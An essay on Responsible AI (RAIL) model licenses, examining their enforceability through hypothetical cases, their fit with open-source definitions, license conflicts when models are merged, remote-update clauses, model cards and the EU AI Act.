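Suppose a hospital builds a patient chatbot on a model under the BigScience OpenRAIL-M. If its legal department approved the license, the hospital would struggle to deny that it had agreed to the terms. Whether it broke them would depend on what the chatbot did. Booking appointments would be fine, but explaining blood test results to a patient would probably count as "medical results interpretation". Summarizing the same results for a doctor would be harder to classify. The model itself might not prevent a violation, since Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer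 requests for medical advice even when their developers' terms prohibited it.

Patients, staff or journalists could notice the violation, since the hospital would have little reason to hide the service. The licensor would be the obvious plaintiff, because the RAIL license would probably not create a contract between the hospital and a patient. A court might order the hospital to stop. Contract damages would be harder to win, because a licensor who gives a model away may lose no money when someone misuses it. The dispute would probably not get that far, though, because the hospital's compliance team would have good reason to seek permission or choose another model before the service opened.

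Suppose a man uses an altered copy of the model to write abusive messages to his former partner. The license almost certainly forbids this, but if he downloaded the copy from a site that had removed the license, he may never have agreed to its terms, and the licensor would need a copyright claim to sue him. His victim would notice the messages but might not know who sent them or which model generated them, and the licensor might never hear about them.

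Even if the victim identified him, she might have no right to sue under the license. The licensor would have a better claim but little reason to pay for a lawsuit. Mitchell observed that a lawyer can only win what the violator has to give, which may be little more than a promise to stop. A judge could punish the man for breaking that promise, but the victim might get the same protection faster from criminal law. Villa thought the license's ban on harassment was likely to be "completely ineffective".

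In October 2022, on a panel transcribed in the Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, Villa applied the same reasoning to governments, whose lawyers also read licenses. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic suggests that a government may read the terms and still refuse them. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute was over a negotiated contract, whereas a government that dislikes a public license can often choose another model.

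### The enforcement record

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term, in a RAIL license or elsewhere. They thought Stable Diffusion offered perfect test cases, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Large developers can afford lawyers, so Henderson and Lemley suspected that legal uncertainty was a bigger obstacle than cost. The lack of lawsuits doesn't prove that the terms are worthless, since some users may have obeyed them, but nobody had shown that a developer could win.

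In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make nonconsensual nude images. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law and sought civil penalties and a court order to stop the operators. It supports Villa's view that public law is a better way to reach people who ignore licenses, although he was thinking mainly of criminal law.

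In March 2023 Meta began sending takedown notices, which ask a website to remove infringing material, to sites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. Meta was objecting to the copying, so the notices didn't test whether it could stop a prohibited use.

Companies that run models on their own servers can more simply close a user's account. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer who had used its model to make a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a presidential candidate. A licensor can't do this once someone has downloaded the weights. Under OpenRAIL-M, the licensor may restrict use remotely, but it would still need a technical way to reach the user's copy.

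### Could better drafting or detection help?

Villa suggested that the drafters treat organizations and serial offenders as separate problems. They could let someone other than the licensor enforce the license, borrowing from the Cryptographic Autonomy License, a software license he credited with pioneering this approach. Or they could accept that, once a model is public, criminal law will probably deal with criminals better than copyright can.

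Mitchell sketched a stronger license that would clearly bind users to the restrictions, require developers to enforce them and pass on reports of suspected violations, and let people harmed by misuse enforce the terms themselves. The Hippocratic License 3.0 already gives victims a right to sue. Such a right would help a harassment victim who can identify the harasser and show that he accepted the license, but it wouldn't help much against an anonymous harasser using a copy of the model stripped of its license terms.

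Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who helped draft the OpenRAIL licenses, called enforcement a challenge on the panel with Villa and didn't claim that the licenses could control every use of a model. He argued that deterring some misuse or enforcing the license in particular cases was still worthwhile, even if these were a very small share of the total. GitLab's *RAIL-M is an imperfectly good start for AI model licenses* (2023) also expected the restrictions to deter some people but called their practical implications unclear. Mitchell agreed that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well, at least against people who read the terms and can be held to account.

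None of them estimated how much misuse the licenses prevent. The benefit of preventing misuse also has to outweigh the useful work that cautious organizations give up. If a hospital abandons a safe, well-tested diagnostic aid because its lawyers can't interpret the license, patients may be worse off.

Deterrence also depends on a realistic chance of getting caught. McDuff and colleagues argue that developers urgently need tools to track whether users follow the restrictions, and warn that people may otherwise grow cynical about the licenses. Existing code scanners can detect RAIL-licensed code in a program but are less able to show how anyone is using it. The researchers suggest better ways for the public to report violations, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks hidden in its output. These could help small developers, who often can't tell where their models end up. A watermark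 might show the harassment victim which model generated the messages, but she would still need to find out who sent them.

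## Are RAIL licenses compatible with open source, and can they govern AI?

Open-source organizations would still object to RAIL's use restrictions even if better tools made them easy to enforce. In his essay on Sonar's site, Villa agreed that the licenses don't meet the Open Source Definition, and he expected any company that wants absolute freedom in running its infrastructure to try to reject them. But he also called them open "in several colloquial senses", because they encourage collaboration, are meant to respect ethical limits (though not the ones free software traditionally observed), and let people use and modify the models widely. He thought individual engineers might use these models even where executives said no, as engineers had once done with Linux.

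Villa also suggested judging openness without reading a license, by asking whether "a community of real people, doing real collaborative work" was forming around a project. Stable Diffusion passed this test easily, because hackers were already making it faster and reducing the memory it needed, and other companies were using it in their core products. Villa didn't think a community was enough, since cryptocurrency had shown that lively communities can grow on dangerously flawed legal premises.

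A company deciding whether to build on a new model also can't apply the test, because no community exists yet, but it can check the license on the first day. Stable Diffusion's community may also have owed more to the model's quality than to its license terms.

### "Openish"

In his November 2022 slides, *Open(ish) ML*, Villa used the word "openish" for projects that take inspiration from traditional open source but don't, or don't yet, follow its rules. On whether machine learning is open, he wrote "I don't care." He argued that the technology was so different that calling it "open" could obscure as much as it explained, and that open source had never been one thing. He thought it more useful to ask which part was open: the training software, the model or the data. BLOOM's code, for example, had standard open-source terms, but its model had use restrictions.

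In *What is this site?*, an introduction to his newsletter, Villa complained that formal definitions of openness had focused too much on intellectual property licensing. The newsletter's opening essay, which *Tagged Cooltech* quotes, describes "open" as a shortcut for a mix of values, rules and techniques. Villa wanted to know whether outsiders could show up and contribute, whether they had any say in how a project was run, and whether the people it affected could understand it. He had little interest in projects that a single company ran internally, even under a formally open license. By that standard, a RAIL model with many outside contributors could be more open than an Apache-licensed model that one company develops alone.

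He also cared about the ethical results of software. In the same essay, he said he was open to licenses that enforced them, but he didn't conclude that licenses must do so. He found it plausible that the corporate style of open source does more good than harm, even though it sometimes helps bad actors, and he was trying not to assume the worst about models with no restrictions.

### The case for unrestricted use

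The Open Source Initiative (OSI) doesn't accept a middle category. After Meta described Llama 2 as open source, the OSI accused the company in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The OSI's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, applies the older rule to AI. People must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. An OpenRAIL model doesn't qualify because of its use restrictions. The definition also requires the code and detailed information about the training data, so releasing the weights alone under Apache isn't enough either.

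Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative, gave a practical argument against use restrictions on an October 2022 panel. He said the founders of free software knew that someone could put their programs in a weapon, but thought restrictions would slow the progress of computer science and achieve very little. He asked whether AI researchers had considered that they might be slowing their own field. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, the OpenRAIL drafter, didn't answer the question and instead explained how regulation could reward use restrictions.

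The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, went further in April 2026 and called RAIL licenses unethical and nonfree. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the foundation's objection that RAIL doesn't require developers to share the training inputs, settings or source code that people need to control their own computing. That is true, but the Apache and MIT licenses don't require it either, so the objection supports copyleft more than it counts against use restrictions. The foundation also argues that restrictions stop people from using software for the common good. This is a better objection to RAIL in particular, because a ban on medical advice also applies to good clinics.

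Use restrictions also raise the question of who should make such rules. In January 2025, as Slashdot reported, the foundation complained that Meta, in its Llama 3.1 license, claimed powers that only elected governments should exercise. Developers who write use restrictions don't answer to voters. But people can avoid a license by choosing another model more easily than they can avoid the law.

Some people would settle the dispute over the name by using a different one. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* summarizes a webinar with Villa, Daniel McDuff, Danish Contractor and Jenny Lee. It reports that some people, whom it doesn't name, wanted to keep "open source" for its existing meaning and call models with use restrictions "responsible source". A post on the OSI's forum, *Open Weights or Open Source AI?*, similarly suggested that Meta call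 its models "open weights".

Others wanted to reconsider the old rules. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the Open Source Initiative's own site, argued that openness can both challenge concentrated power and help create it, and that open licensing urgently needed another look. Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* also treated the definition as something that could change, and looked for useful "open(ish)" elements in the Llama 2 release.

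A new name would make it clearer what people are getting, but asking permission would still be a burden, and a developer who combines several models may have to ask several licensors.

### Combining models with different restrictions

Each project can write its own list of forbidden uses, so Villa wondered whether each list was really a separate license, and whether people could mix or chain models with different lists. His "knee-jerk reaction" was that having different lists would cause conflicts, though he thought it might also let the licenses improve faster.

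Suppose a company merges two models by combining their weights. One is under the BigScience OpenRAIL-M license, and the other is under a later license from BigCode, an open research project on models that write code. The BigScience license forbids any medical advice, while the BigCode license forbids it only as a substitute for professional advice. The BigCode license also forbids making malware, which the BigScience license doesn't list separately.

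The merged model is a derivative of both, so both lists of restrictions apply, and the company has to follow the stricter rule wherever they differ. It can't use the model to make malware or to offer medical advice, even as a supplement to a doctor's. The bans can't contradict each other, because the company can obey them all by doing none of the banned things. BigScience requires derivatives to keep "at minimum" the same restrictions, which allows them to add more.

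Still, each merge can only make the list longer, unless a licensor agrees to an exception. Developers also have to find the terms of every model that went into theirs. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) describes how license duties now pass through long chains of fine-tuning, compression and merging, and argues that compliance tools made for ordinary software can't fully handle them.

If the company chains the models instead, so that one works on the other's output, each license covers only its own model. The company could send medical questions to B alone, provided B doesn't replace a doctor. But if A explains a blood test and B translates the explanation, the company has still used A for something A's license forbids. BigScience's terms also forbid any use of the output that breaks the license, so A's restrictions still apply when B translates the text.

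Licenses conflict when one requires a permission that another forbids. SIL International's RAIL license for models of indigenous languages forbids downstream commercial use. Someone could merge such a model with one under the BigScience license and release the result for noncommercial use, because the BigScience license requires derivatives to keep its restrictions but not its permissions. But one variant of the CreativeML license requires derivatives to keep the original's open permissions too, including commercial use. Nobody could merge a model under that variant with SIL's and distribute the result without breaking one of the licenses.

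The GPL would create a similar conflict, although Villa didn't discuss it. Anyone who passes on GPL software may not add further restrictions, but OpenRAIL requires them, so a developer who combined GPL and OpenRAIL material into a single work couldn't satisfy both licenses. Running an OpenRAIL model with separate GPL software should be safer, since OpenRAIL-M doesn't cover the code. The Affero GPL, a version of the GPL written for online services, lets users remove some restrictions that others have added, as the Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) explains.

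At least one small project, ccBT, combines a RAIL license with GPL version 2 anyway. According to its documentation, the GPL permits distribution and derivatives but the RAIL license doesn't. If the developers own all the code, they may offer it on any terms, but their users receive contradictory ones.

License conflicts are common in AI, though RAIL causes few of them. Wang and colleagues studied supply chains linking software, models and datasets, and found at least one conflict in 52% of them. Many of the conflicts involved a work with no license. Pairings of an unlicensed model with one under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M made up only 0.89% of conflicts between models and their base models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* counts a conflict when someone releases a RAIL model's derivative without its restrictions. This is probably more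 common than a conflict between two licenses with incompatible lists of restrictions, because it takes only one careless developer.

RAIL's creators have tried to make the lists of use restrictions more alike. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues found that existing lists overlapped heavily and proposed a license generator with a mandatory base set, to which developers could add restrictions for their own field. Villa had warned against "premature standardization". The generator would allow some experiments, but it would fix the base set before those clauses had been tested in court.

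BigCode instead let distributors replace its restrictions with similar ones that serve the same purpose. *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) explains that the project tested OpenRAIL clauses against commercial contracts and found that companies struggled to fit the original wording into those contracts. This flexibility helps, but a company now has to judge whether its version is close enough to the original.

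### Control over running models

Villa considered the duty to use the latest version of a model, together with the licensor's right to update it remotely, "in some ways the most radical clause in the license". It gave an outsider control over systems a company was already running. He thought many businesses would dislike this even more than the ethical restrictions.

He also asked what would happen when an update conflicted with someone's changes. Suppose a medical publisher adapts an image generator to draw anatomy, and the developer's next version blocks all nudity. The publisher must make reasonable efforts to use the new version, even though it can't draw the anatomy the publisher needs. The license doesn't explain how to resolve this.

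Later licenses dropped much of the clause. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, dated 24 November 2022, the same autumn as Villa's essay, omitted the duty to run the latest version. The BigCode license removed both that duty and the right to send electronic updates. It still lets the licensor restrict a use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise". These terms solve the publisher's problem, but a company that doesn't want outsiders to control its systems could still object.

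### Guardrails and model cards

On the October 2022 panel, Villa said that a license "can only set guardrails", while a model card can inform people. He credited Muñoz Ferrandis with reminding him that model cards were probably much more important for AI. A license must either allow or forbid a use, but a card can show that a model works well on one group of patients and badly on another, so that a hospital can decide where to use it.

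Kat Walsh, the general counsel of Creative Commons, wanted regulators to concentrate on what people do with AI rather than on how it works. Villa partly disagreed. He thought that when people can't judge a decision by its outcome, they need to know more about who or what is making it, and he gave his recent jury duty as an example. Nobody can easily check whether a verdict is correct, so the court had spent two weeks choosing jurors and asking about their views on subjects like drugs and the police. He compared this to writing a model card for each juror.

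Villa therefore suggested that RAIL's drafters consider requiring transparency instead of specific conduct. The license would help "real world" regulators understand AI systems, and those regulators would make the rules. Such a license might even satisfy the Open Source Definition, because it could leave people free to run the model for any purpose.

BigCode adopted part of this idea in 2023. Anyone who shares its model must pass on the existing documentation, and anyone who shares a modified version must document the changes to at least the same standard. *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* compares this to the requirement in open-source licenses to include a copy of the license. The documentation requirement is easier to check than a ban on harassment because anyone can see whether a published model has a model card.

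But BigCode kept its list of forbidden uses and added the documentation duty, while Villa had proposed that the duty replace the list. The duty also applies only to sharing, so a bank that uses the model internally to assess loans doesn't have to provide documentation, though a company that offers the model online does. And a model card describes the model, not how the bank uses it, so a regulator would still have to ask the bank about that.

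Villa later became more cautious about voluntary documentation. In KDnuggets' *AI and Open Source Software*, he noted research suggesting that developers were still using model cards poorly. He thought good records of models and their data would take years and might require government intervention.

### Can a license create norms?

Walsh doubted that licenses could shape behavior much. She had once thought copyright licenses might build social norms, but had come to believe they were mainly good for protecting economic rights. Many people who think about norms have "never even read the licenses", she said. Creative Commons asks researchers to credit the sources of their data even when copyright doesn't require it, but it does so outside the license.

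Before Walsh raised these doubts, Muñoz Ferrandis had told the panel that BigScience needed something right away. He expected regulation to take about three years, and neither the OSI nor Creative Commons offered a license that addressed the group's concerns. He said a license wasn't a "silver bullet". Later, he argued that model developers don't think about copyright when they choose a license, but treat it as a "carrier" and a social institution, so it can spread an idea whether or not copyright covers the model.

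Muñoz Ferrandis and Walsh could both be right. Someone who picks OpenRAIL from a menu on Hugging Face tells others that the model's uses should have limits, even if none of them read the list of restrictions. This supports Muñoz Ferrandis's view of licenses as a social signal. But a short statement of principles, which is closer to what Walsh wanted, could send the same signal without exposing a hospital to a copyright claim.

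Villa accepted some responsibility for the habit of relying on licenses. When programmers asked how to control what others did with their work, lawyers like him had long told them to use a copyright license. The advice was easy to follow because it meant adding a text file to a directory, whereas an alternative such as a data trust requires someone to set up an organization. He thought AI was now showing the limits of that advice.

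### Global communities and European law

Open-source licenses work across borders partly because nearly every country has joined the Berne Convention, a treaty that sets common rules for copyright. On the panel, Villa described the convention to programmers as a platform on which national laws build. AI also involves privacy, liability and rights in data, which have no equivalent platform. Villa admitted that he had no good ideas for making rules for a global community under laws that aren't global.

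Villa (2023), in *AI and Open*, warned that if the United States, Europe and China each required a different model, open communities would lose many of the benefits of working together. RAIL licenses have a smaller version of this problem because they ban illegal uses, so the same license can allow something in one country and forbid it in another. But Villa also saw an advantage for open projects, since many proposed rules required transparency and open developers already worked in public.

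In 2022, it seemed that European law might make use restrictions valuable. Muñoz Ferrandis told the panel about a July draft of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted developers of general-purpose AI from the costly duties for high-risk systems if they explicitly ruled out high-risk uses. A list of forbidden uses would have saved them money. The Council of the EU's December draft kept a similar provision, and BigCode wrote its license with such rules in mind. Open Future predicted in February 2023 that OpenRAIL might become more a tool for complying with regulation than a form of self-regulation.

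The final Act, adopted in 2024, bases an exemption on openness instead. It exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if their license lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights and certain other information. Models that pose a systemic risk don't qualify. A license that forbids a list of uses fits this wording less easily than the Apache license does, so restrictions that would have helped a developer under the 2022 drafts could make this exemption harder to claim.
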